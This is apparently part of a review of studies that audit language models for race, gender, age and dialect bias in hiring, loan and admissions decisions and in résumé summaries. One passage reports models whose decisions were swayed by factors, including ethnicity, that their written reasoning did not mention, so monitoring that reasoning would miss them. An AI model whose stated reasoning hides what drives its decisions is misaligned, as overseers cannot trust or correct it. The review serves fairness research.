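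When the models compared applicants, post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants relative to younger ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. This relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. The change was in the same direction when the researchers had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, with post-training putting older applicants at a disadvantage of 0.075 points.

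The share of people whom nearly every model rejected did not carry over from two-way choices to individual ratings. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave them less than an even chance of a callback. After post-training, this share ranged across demographic groups from 12.2% to 21.7% in the two-way choices and from 47% to 55% with ratings. One applicant always wins a two-way choice, but a model that rates applicants separately can give them all low ratings. An employer could have learned from either test that older applicants would be at a disadvantage, but not how many people nearly every model would reject in the other type of task.

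The two-way choices also tended to favour Black and female applicants over White and male ones. This is further evidence that comparing candidates does not always bring out bias against minorities.

The largest difference between scoring and ranking comes from a weaker study. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini gave résumés from five racial groups nearly identical average scores, from 4.38 to 4.43. When it ranked lists of five résumés, one from each group, Black candidates had an average rank of 1.7 and Native American candidates 4.3, where 1 is best. *FAIRE* gives no confidence intervals, and its text puts the Black candidates' average rank at 1.3 instead. The 1.7 figure is more plausible because the five average ranks must add up to 15. The résumés in each list also came from different people, so differences in quality could have contributed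 to the gap.

### From ratings to a shortlist

An employer can have the model score applicants one at a time and interview those with the highest scores, without ever asking it to rank them. How much a bias in the scores affects who gets interviewed depends partly on the length of the shortlist.

Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and one group's average is d standard deviations higher. The employer interviews everyone whose score is at least c standard deviations above the overall average. The selection ratio, which is the lower group's chance of an interview divided by the higher group's, is

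selection ratio = (1 − Φ(c + d/2)) / (1 − Φ(c − d/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the results are as follows.

| Share interviewed | Higher group | Lower group | Gap (percentage points) | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 21.4% | 18.6% | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1.0 | 0.81 |
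| 1% | 1.14% | 0.88% | 0.3 | 0.77 |

As the shortlist gets shorter, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio also falls, which is worse. The same scores could therefore look fairer or less fair on a shorter list, depending on the metric. At 5%, the ratio is just above 0.8, the level below which American regulators see a rough warning sign.

The effect of a bias also depends on how much scores vary in the applicant pool. Suppose a model adds one point to every application from one group. If scores in the whole pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, the bias is 0.1 standard deviations. Among finalists of similar quality, the standard deviation might be only 2 points, so the same bias is 0.5 standard deviations. If the employer then picks half the finalists, the other group's selection rate is 0.67 times the favored group's. An audit on a wide range of résumés could make a model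 look much safer than it would be for choosing among finalists.

Changing the length of the shortlist can even reverse the direction of the bias if the groups' scores have different spreads. Suppose group A averages 0.1 standard deviations higher than group B, but B's scores are spread 10% more widely. If the employer interviews half of all applicants, it interviews 52% of A and 48% of B. If it interviews about 6%, it interviews 5.5% of A and 6.1% of B, because B has more applicants with very high scores. Comparing average ratings would therefore identify the favored group correctly for the long shortlist but not for the short one.

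Real scores can also depart from a bell curve in ways that make the formula less reliable. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring data, Black names had a rating advantage of about 0.04 standard deviations. With 56% of applicants shortlisted, the formula predicts a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in their favour. The models' yes-or-no decisions instead produced a gap of −0.2 points, with an interval that excludes anything close to 1.6. One possible reason is that few of the 12 hiring profiles were borderline.

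Coarse rating scales also produce ties. If 30% of applicants get the top mark on a scale from 1 to 5 and the employer can interview only 5%, the ratings cannot determine whom to interview. Choosing at random among the tied applicants would preserve whatever balance the ratings produced. Asking the model to rank them would add a new task, which the employer would also have to audit.

In the résumé experiment by Cyberey and colleagues, average score gaps barely predicted selection. For some groups, a larger score gap went with a larger selection gap, while for others it went with a smaller one. Ranking the models by their average gaps often made the more biased ones look fairer. An auditor who has the individual scores can avoid relying on averages or bell curves by drawing many pools of applicants, selecting as many from each pool as the employer plans to interview, and counting how many people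 from each group are selected.

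## Summarising applicants and selecting them

An auditor can use a model's scores to simulate which applicants would be selected. Summaries don't include scores, so if a model summarises each résumé and a recruiter then decides whom to interview, the auditor has to work out whether a change in a summary's wording would change the recruiter's decision.

### Why bias is harder to see in a summary

When a model shortlists Emily and rejects Lakisha on the same résumé, the difference is obvious, and so is who gained. Summaries are harder to compare, because two summaries of one résumé nearly always differ a little and both can be good. One might start with the applicant's degree and the other with their latest job. There is no single correct summary to check them against, and often no way to tell which would get the applicant an interview.

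Researchers measure features of the text that might influence a reader, commonly its length, tone (how positive the words are) and agency (how far it presents someone as making decisions and getting things done). These features are only indirect measures of harm, and they can suggest the opposite of the real effect.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of notes on 617 older people receiving care from a London council, and had several models summarise both. Gemma, a small open model from Google, played down women's needs, which matters because councils give care to the people who need it most. Its summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men, and about 8% more about mental health. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same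 notes had "subsequent health complications". Gemma also wrote more positively about women, so an auditor who looked only at tone would have concluded that it favoured them.

Rickman's two automatic measures of tone had a correlation of only 0.09 across his summaries. Longer summaries scored as more positive on one measure and more negative on the other. He tested Llama 3 in the same way and found no significant gender differences on any measure, so the problem isn't common to all models.

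Another approach is to check which people and facts a summary includes. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found no evidence that a person's gender affected how prominently they featured in summaries of news articles. When gender bias did occur, it often involved details the model had made up. Mekky and colleagues took HALF's summarising test from this work.

### Résumé summaries and résumé rankings

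*Small Changes, Large Consequences* comes closest to the employer's problem, because it tests both summarising and selecting résumés. Seshadri and colleagues collected real résumés through social media and had a model write 525 synthetic ones based on them, covering 22 professions. They added 1,175 résumés from a public dataset and 154 job advertisements from LinkedIn. They then made four versions of each résumé, all with the surname Williams, using first names typical of Black women, White women, Black men and White men. For the synthetic résumés, they also made versions whose awards, volunteering and clubs matched the applicant's supposed identity.

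Six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised the résumés. The researchers scored each summary on five measures: reading ease, reading time, tone, subjectivity, and whether the text showed the person in a good light. For each measure, they ran t-tests on pairs of summaries whose names differed in race or gender. A t-test checks whether the average difference is too large to be chance. Their metric was

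invariance violations = number of t-tests that found a difference / total number of t-tests

The researchers varied the length of the summary, whether it was in the first or third person, and how much randomness the model used. Each model therefore had 80 tests for race and 80 for gender in each run. Mixtral 8x7B, the worst model, had race violations in 16.76% of tests on average, or about 13 of the 80. Every model's rate of gender violations was at or near zero.

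Four embedding models, which represent whole texts as lists of numbers, ranked the résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement. The researchers took the top n résumés for each job, changed the names and counted how many dropped out:

exclusion = number of the top n résumés that fall below position n after the change / n

If two of the top five résumés drop out, exclusion is 40%. With the synthetic résumés, average exclusion from the top five was 45.75%. Averaged over lists of different lengths, exclusion was 31.78% when the name's gender changed and 31.66% when its race changed.

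This looks at first like a serious failure of transfer. Gender appears to make no difference in the summaries, but it matters as much as race in the rankings, where changing the name removes nearly half of the top five applicants.

### Whether the two results are comparable

The summaries and the rankings came from different models. Embedding models cannot write summaries, and the researchers did not ask the six language models to rank anyone. The study therefore shows that two stages of a hiring system can behave differently, but not whether a model that summarises fairly also selects fairly.

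The two metrics also count different things, since the 16.76% is a share of statistical tests and the 45.75% is a share of résumés. Seshadri and colleagues confuse the two in their discussion, where they describe a worst-case result of about 20% as the share of candidates whom the summaries presented less favourably. A test can find a difference even when the shift across all the summaries is tiny. With 525 pairs, a single t-test can detect an average shift as small as about 0.12 standard deviations, before any correction for the number of tests. So 13 violations out of 80 could mean that Mixtral's summaries differed by race in ways that no recruiter would notice.

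To check that their measures were relevant to recruiters, Seshadri and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to six human resources professionals. Some pairs differed in whether they gave figures for the applicant's achievements. Most of the professionals had a preference, though they didn't always agree, and all five measures detected the differences. This is reassuring about the measures, but the researchers had made these summaries different on purpose. Changing an applicant's name may produce much smaller differences, and the exercise doesn't show whether those would affect who gets an interview.

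A more basic problem is that the metrics measure different things. The t-tests detect a shift in one direction. If changing the name made half of the summaries more positive and the other half less positive by the same amount, the average would stay the same and there would be no violation. Exclusion counts every résumé that drops out, whichever group gains. A ranking that was erratic but favoured no group would score badly on exclusion, while equally erratic summaries would pass the t-tests.

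The researchers also scored the rankings with a metric closer to the one for summaries. They pooled all four versions of every résumé and tested whether the four groups were equally common near the top of the ranking. The groups were significantly unequal for only 3.66% of job advertisements, averaged across the models. When the researchers combined the advertisements for each occupation, which gave each test more data, the figure rose to 30.68%. The rankings can therefore look fairer or much less fair than Mixtral's summaries, depending on how the researchers group the same data.

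The choice of metric reversed the ranking of the embedding models. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 had the lowest exclusion of the four but the most unequal groups at the top. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had the most equal groups but was one of the two models with the highest exclusion.

Edits unrelated to race or gender changed the rankings about as much as edits that changed the race or gender a name suggested. Replacing one White woman's name with another's pushed nearly as many résumés out of the top results as replacing it with a Black woman's or a White man's. Replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the résumés that Mistral's embedding model had ranked in its top five. Most of the exclusion therefore seems to come from rankings that change with almost any edit, probably because many résumés had very similar scores. The researchers did not test edits unrelated to race or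 gender on the summaries.

Averaging over all the models and both directions hides some gender bias. With Mistral's model, 63.28% of the top five dropped out when men's names became women's, but only 27.93% when women's names became men's. With the other three models, more dropped out when women's names became men's. An employer would therefore have to check the model it planned to use.

### Directional bias and instability

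A name can affect decisions in two ways. With directional bias, one group gains more often than it loses. With instability, changing the name changes the decision, but the gains and losses are about equal for each group. A name-swap audit can measure both. Let a be the share of pairs in which the model advances only the White-named applicant, and b the share in which it advances only the Black-named one. Then

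callback gap = a − b

flip rate = a + b

GPT-3.5-turbo had a flip rate of 5.8% and a gap of about 2.1 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues. If a and b had both been 2.9%, the flip rate would have been the same but the gap would have been zero. The gap alone would then not have shown that one pair in seventeen received different decisions because of a name.

Instability is less serious than directional bias for anyone worried about discrimination against a group, but it is still unfair to the applicants who lose out, since nothing in their applications explains the decision.

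Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for both problems in résumé summaries. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and matched them with real job postings. Each résumé had eight versions, with names typical of men and women from four racial groups. Four models wrote a total of 982,656 summaries. Each summary was supposed to give facts from the résumé in three sentences, then assess in a fourth how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to leave out sensitive details and refer to the applicant as "they".

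The factual sentences were largely stable. Between groups, the average length of a whole summary differed by less than one token (a word or part of a word), and the average tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. An automatic fact-checker's confidence was lower for some versions of GPT-4o-mini's third sentence than for others. But one of the researchers read 50 third sentences, drawn from all four models, that the checker had marked as doubtful. Of these, 40 were faithful paraphrases and only three contained invented claims.

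The evaluative sentence varied more. A model can write different summaries even when nothing about the applicant has changed, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. They set a threshold at the difference in agency that only 5% of pairs with the same name exceeded. When Gemma summarised the same résumé under an Asian man's name and a White woman's, 9.7% of pairs exceeded that threshold. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was not much above 5% for any combination of groups.

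These large differences favoured each group about equally often, so they suggest instability rather than directional bias. The scores may also exaggerate how much the texts differ. In one pair that Llama wrote for a chief executive's job, the sentence about the Black man scored 0.90 for agency and the one about the Asian woman scored 0.08. His sentence listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", while hers mentioned "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board". It is hard to guess which candidate a recruiter would prefer based on these sentences.

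### How a summary passes bias on to a later decision

Nghiem and colleagues then tested whether the wording affected decisions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, once from the résumé, once from the evaluative sentence alone and once from the full summary. The main test used summaries written by Gemma and covered eight versions of each of 5,000 combinations of résumé and job.

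Judges that read the résumés showed directional bias. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest average scores to Black and Hispanic women and its lowest to White and Asian men. The effect was statistically clear but very small, as the applicant's group explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. When the same judge read only the evaluative sentence, the bias in its fit scores was too small to detect. The change was less clear with Gemma as the judge, because the applicant's group explained about 0.03% of the variation with résumés and 0.02% with evaluative sentences.

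We would expect hiding the name to produce some of this improvement. The judges could see the name on the résumé, but the summaries almost never included it, so any bias had to come through the wording. The statistical test was also rather insensitive. It treated the eight groups as separate samples of applicants, although each group contained the same résumés. A test that compared the eight versions of each résumé might have found a small directional bias in the evaluative sentences.

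The decisions became less stable, however. Suppose an applicant needs a score of at least 6 to go forward, and k of the eight versions reach it. Each of these k versions forms a pair with each of the 8 − k versions that fail, and eight versions make 28 pairs in all, so

flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

If four versions pass, the flip rate is 4 × 4 / 28, or 57%. If seven pass, it is 7 × 1 / 28, or 25%. If all eight pass or all fail, it is zero. The table gives the average over the 5,000 combinations.

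| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé, with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

An average of 8.8% could mean that 35% of the applicants had one version out of line with the other seven, or that 15% had versions that split four against four. Either way, the share of applicants affected was much higher than 8.8%.

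Few employers would give a recruiter only the evaluative sentence. With the full summary, decisions flipped about as often as with the résumé, slightly less often for one judge and slightly more often for the other. The three factual sentences seem to have made the scores more stable. So an employer who switched from résumés to full summaries would have little reason to expect more erratic decisions overall.

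The evaluative sentence still influenced the scores in some cases. Nghiem and colleagues picked out the tenth of cases in which the sentence's agency varied most between names. When GPT-4o-mini judged the full summaries in these cases, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% when it judged the résumés. In the remaining cases, the figures were 5.1% and 5.3%. So changes in wording did affect the decision, but mainly when they were large. The effect was much weaker when GPT-4o-mini had written the summaries, with 7.8% for the summaries and 5.7% for the résumés.

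Names were often not the underlying cause of extreme differences between summaries. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of the cases with an extreme difference between names also had an extreme difference between two runs with the same name. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Changing the name therefore mostly affected summaries that changing the random seed would have affected anyway. These tended to be summaries of applicants who had held many jobs or were a weaker match for the position.

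The table gives no baseline flip rate for two summaries written under the same name, so we can't tell how many of the flips in the second and third rows were due to the name. Because of the link with random seeds, Nghiem and colleagues suggest that an employer could generate each summary twice and have a person review the applicants whose assessments change. The employer wouldn't need to know anyone's race, but would miss roughly a quarter of the cases in which a name makes a large difference.

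Both judges were small language models that are now old. Evidence from outside hiring suggests that summaries influence people too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Spiro (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary at the top. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and intentions closer to its position than people who saw none. But some summaries stressed the harms of something and others its benefits, which is a far bigger difference than that between "staff management" and "the ability to direct staff". We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much such small changes matter to a recruiter.

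### The same models deciding and writing

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave both tasks to the same two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which avoided the main weakness of Seshadri and colleagues' comparison. They worked with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. Instead of résumés, they used the 70 requests from Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 audit, such as applications for loans, visas and jobs. Each request was about 120 words long and included points for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, in both English and Dutch, and either stated gender and background or implied them with a name.

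In the decision task, the models answered yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of a yes. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender and background, both models favoured women over men, 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds, and African-Americans over European-Americans. The effects were generally weaker when only a name indicated gender and background. The largest gap was 19.5 percentage points, between African-Americans and European-Americans in GPT-4o's Dutch answers. This figure covers only the ten requests whose answer was not almost certain from the start. Over all 70 requests, the gap was 3.7 points.

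For the summarising task, the models summarised the requests. A program then removed the words that revealed the applicant's age, gender or background, and the researchers asked the yes-or-no question again using the summaries. The table shows how belonging to a group changed the odds that GPT-4o answered yes in English when the original request stated the group.

| Comparison | Decision from the request | Decision from the summary |
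|---|---|---|
| African-American rather than European-American | +39% | −0.1% |
| Woman rather than man | +11% | −0.3% |
| Aged 25 rather than 65 | +26% | +1.1% |

Results were similar in the other conditions. The only significant effect in the summaries was for age, with GPT-3.5 in English, and Huijzer and Chen say it could be due to chance because they tested so many effects. Length and tone also hardly differed between groups.

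The same models made biased decisions but wrote summaries that showed almost no bias, so someone who had tested only the summaries would have missed the bias in the decisions. In this respect, the Dutch study supports the impression that Seshadri and colleagues gave, without the problem of different models.

The design explains part of the disagreement, though. In the decision task the models knew the applicant's group, while in the summarising task they had to decide without knowing it. If the program had left the words "African-American" and "woman" in the summaries, the models might well have favoured the same groups again. The result shows that the models did not reveal much about the applicant's group in the rest of the text. This is useful to an employer who hides names from recruiters, but much less useful to one whose recruiters see the name at the top of each summary. A request of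 120 words also leaves a model little to omit, whereas a summary of a two-page résumé has to leave out most of it.

Keita and colleagues also compared text with a decision, by having five models estimate a salary for each résumé and write a recommendation of up to three sentences. In every model, the women's recommendations contained more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting agency than the men's. The models were mostly repeating gendered descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés. When the researchers removed those words from both recommendations in each pair, most of the difference disappeared. Measuring tone would have revealed almost nothing, because it differed between men and women by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

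The follow-up with identical descriptions gives a cleaner comparison. Three models still suggested higher pay for men when they played an ordinary recruiter, by 1.2% to 1.5%. Only one of the 16 comparisons of warmth and agency in the recommendations was significant, and in that one the men's text had less agency. For the ordinary recruiter, the confidence intervals also ruled out differences as large as those in the main experiment, so the lack of significant differences was not simply due to too small a test. Three models could therefore describe men and women in nearly the same terms and still suggest paying the men more, and an auditor who read only the recommendations would have had no reason to suspect the pay gap.

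## From hiring to other decisions, other signals and newer models

An employer's audit of a model may stop applying even if the employer keeps asking the model the same kind of question. The provider may replace the model, or the employer may start using it to judge borrowers as well as job applicants. Applications may reveal people's backgrounds through a dialect or a hobby instead of a name, or arrive in another language. Researchers have studied all of these changes, in most cases while keeping the form of the model's answer the same.

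### Newer models

Gao and colleagues' name-swap audit is useful for comparing models because all 14 answered the same yes-or-no question about the same pairs of applicants. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-sounding names or women.

| Model | Released | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Flip rate when the name's race changed |
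|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four had no clear gap. An employer that audited GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 and later switched to GLM-5.1 would be wrong about which group the model favours. If it had also lowered its bar for Black applicants enough to cancel the old gap, it would have widened GLM-5.1's gap from 1.6 points to about 3.7.

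Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in alignment training caused the reversal. Their data can't confirm this, because only one of the models predates 2024 and the models also differ in size and developer. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none.

Names can also still affect decisions when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither group, but its decision changed with the name more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. Some of these changes may have other causes. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the racial audit and 45% in the gender audit, although the prompt and the job postings were the same. This difference suggests that something besides the names differed between the two runs, but the paper does not explain it.

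The correlation between racial and gender bias, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign of a common mechanism, is only about 0.31 across the 13 models with figures for both, and −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap. Among the newer models, then, an audit for racial bias gives very little indication of which model has the larger gender gap.

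In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested more directly how long an audit stays valid by repeating one over 13 months. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. In every run, the models gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from three less prestigious universities. This preference persisted when newer models replaced older ones, but its size changed.

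Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its preference for elite universities was about four fifths as large as before, even with the same dated model name and identical prompts. Facchini could not determine what had changed under that name. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer's audit could have stopped applying to the model they were using even though they had changed nothing.

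A Harvard degree is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that the preference for it is unfair. Facchini also chose this preference partly because it is large. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a racial gap of a point or two could reverse much more easily.

### Hiring, loans and university admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* compares decisions about whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The researchers tested seven models that reasoned in writing before answering yes or no, and looked for factors that swayed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. They showed a language model 30 applications for each task and had it propose factors that might matter, such as gender or the tone of the writing. A second model rewrote each application in two versions, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third checked whether the versions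 also differed in other relevant ways, and this check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

The tested model then judged both versions. The researchers kept a factor if the model significantly favoured one version, after correcting for the number of factors. Another model then read the reasoning in the pairs where the two decisions differed. If more than 30% of those pairs cited the factor, the researchers set it aside, since anyone monitoring the reasoning could have noticed it.

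In one pair of loan applications, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Over 1,490 pairs, the model approved the minority applicant 6.0 percentage points more often, and it almost never gave ethnicity as a reason.

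The direction of demographic bias carried over well between the three tasks. In six of the models, all 22 gender effects and all 21 racial or ethnic effects favoured women or minorities. Many of these are variants of the same test, such as changing a first name and changing a pronoun, so there are far fewer than 43 independent results. The effects were also smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés.

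It is less clear whether a bias found in one task will appear in the same model on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B favoured women in hiring, loans and admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured them by up to 5.1 points in hiring, but the study reports no such effect in the other two tasks. With typical sample sizes, the method could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 4 or 5 points, so it may have missed a smaller bias in Claude on those tasks. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic gap in hiring, lending or medical triage, so even the direction of a bias may depend on the models and test cases.

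The researchers also took three factors unrelated to race or gender that had affected decisions in only one task and tested them in the other two. The table shows the change in the share of applications accepted, in percentage points.

| Factor | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal writing | −1.3, not significant | +3.3 to +4.4, not mentioned | Openly cited, so not tested |
| Good English | +21.5, cited in 79% of responses | +2.1 to +4.8, not mentioned | Openly cited, so not tested |
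| Fluent Spanish | +4.0, not mentioned | −0.5, not significant | +4.8, not significant |

Formal writing helped applicants get a loan but not a job interview. Good English mattered in both tasks, though far more in hiring. The models mentioned it in their reasoning only in hiring, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed the preference for good English in lending.

The results for Spanish are harder to interpret. The estimate for admissions is larger than the one for hiring, so the "not significant" result for admissions probably reflects a smaller sample. The loan test also seems to have used a different model (Gemma 3 12B) from the hiring test (QwQ-32B).

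A model's comments on a person's background can also vary by domain. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, counting them in an applicant's favour in admissions but describing them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting" in lending. The study excludes biases that a model openly cites, so a shorter list of biases in one domain doesn't mean the model is fairer there.

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, but it favoured applicants with female names by 3.3 points in the loan test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Both tests used names and asked for a yes or no. However, the loan test had the model reason before answering, while the hiring audit allowed only one word, so the change of domain may not be the cause of the reversal.

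### How an application signals someone's group

An applicant's writing can reveal their background to a model just as a name can, but most name-swap audits keep the writing the same. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues compared models' responses to African American English and standard American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that the models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named race explicitly, the associations were more favourable. Training with human feedback widened this difference, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A test that stated people's race would have made these models look much fairer than one that used their dialect.

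More recent work still finds dialect bias. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested which stereotypical traits models associated with tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The bias was stronger when the model was given both tweets together, and also when the prompt named the dialects. In the older models, by contrast, naming race had made the associations more favourable. But these tests mostly measure associations, which can be a poor guide to decisions. An employer that uses a model to screen cover letters or interview transcripts would need to vary the dialect and compare which applicants get through.

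Stating a person's group tends to have a stronger effect than implying it, as in Huijzer and Chen's study, where the decisions favoured women and African-Americans. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also identified explicit labels as the main cause of bias when six open models played recruiters, but that bias was against women and non-White candidates. Women's scores fell when the job advertisement used assertive, stereotypically masculine language, and non-White candidates' scores fell when it used coded exclusionary language. The effect of a label can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

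Employers often remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination, but models can still infer ethnicity and gender from what is left. When Tan and colleagues had models guess both from their nameless Singapore résumés, every model tested had an accuracy of at least 0.91 for each, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages an applicant spoke, but could identify gender clearly only from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

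These details also affected the outcome. When two résumés differed only in the languages listed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language. Overall, the models preferred Chinese and Caucasian men, while the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study leaned towards women and Black applicants. The different signals may not explain this contrast, because the countries and groups also differed.

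Knowing a language can also help an applicant. In a small follow-up to *Biases in the Blind Spot*, fluent Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points in four models. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin clearly helped with only one model. The researchers think the models may have treated Spanish partly as a sign of ethnicity. These results are tentative at best because the follow-up used only 200 pairs for each language and model.

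Real job applications usually contain several signals at once. Keita and colleagues combined names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and gendered descriptions, then separated some of them in an experiment with 300 résumés. The table shows how much each set of signals raised the salary estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Stereotypically male descriptions | Both |
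|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The first two effects add up to the third. An audit that changed only the name, title and pronouns would have found about three fifths of DeepSeek's gap but only a third of Mistral's. When the models played a senior expert instead, the male descriptions still raised the salary estimates of all four models.

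GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback decisions, but gave men higher salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' main experiment. That salary gap came from the descriptions. With those held constant, the model gave men slightly lower estimates, if anything. The difference between the two audits may therefore come from the signal at least as much as from whether the model was asked about hiring or pay.

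The audit also has to use signals that the model recognises. When Keita and colleagues checked this, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap between Black and White applicants in this study may therefore be a gap between applicants whose race is clear to the model and those whose race isn't. This could be one reason the racial gaps varied so much between models. When the models played the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

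### Other languages

A bias found in English sometimes appears in another language. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, as many recent models do on English résumés. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, so the bias depended mainly on the name, much as it does in English.

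In the loan tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, *Biases in the Blind Spot* found six significant demographic biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. It did not test the differences between languages directly, so some of the biases may exist in all three but have reached significance only in English. In a different kind of test, *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) had six models attribute personality traits to men and women in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The strength of the stereotypes varied about 2.5 times as widely across models and languages as it does among people in 48 countries.

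The most detailed comparison across languages is of software that finds candidates before anyone decides about them. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, had 11 embedding models rank synthetic freelancer profiles for 200 project descriptions. They made masculine and feminine versions of 669 profiles in five languages, changing only pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings. The models ranked each version against the same competitors.

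They measured how many places a profile moved on average, and in which direction. For the second measure, they ranked the moves from smallest to largest and gave bigger moves more weight:

direction = (weight of moves favouring the feminine version − weight of moves favouring the masculine version) / total weight

The direction is −1 if every move favours the masculine version, however small the moves are. The table gives the direction for five of the models, with the average number of places moved in brackets.

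| Embedding model | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (small) | +0.83 (0.1) | −0.93 (310) | −0.97 (369) | −0.97 (457) |
| E5 (base) | −0.99 (0.4) | −0.99 (525) | −0.98 (471) | −0.97 (442) |
| Arctic Embed (medium) | +0.01 (0.0) | −0.03 (162) | +0.25 (166) | +0.26 (142) |
| Arctic Embed (large, version 2) | −0.27 (0.0) | −0.04 (114) | +0.12 (121) | −0.10 (113) |
| Qwen3 | +0.98 (0.5) | −0.22 (106) | −0.21 (80) | −0.46 (123) |

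An audit in English would have found no problem, because no model moved a profile by even half a place on average. Dutch rankings didn't change at all. In French, Spanish and German, changing the grammatical gender moved profiles by 80 places or more. Most of these moves were too far down the list for a recruiter to notice, but some affected the top. When at least one version of a French profile made E5 (base)'s top ten, both versions did only 20% of the time.

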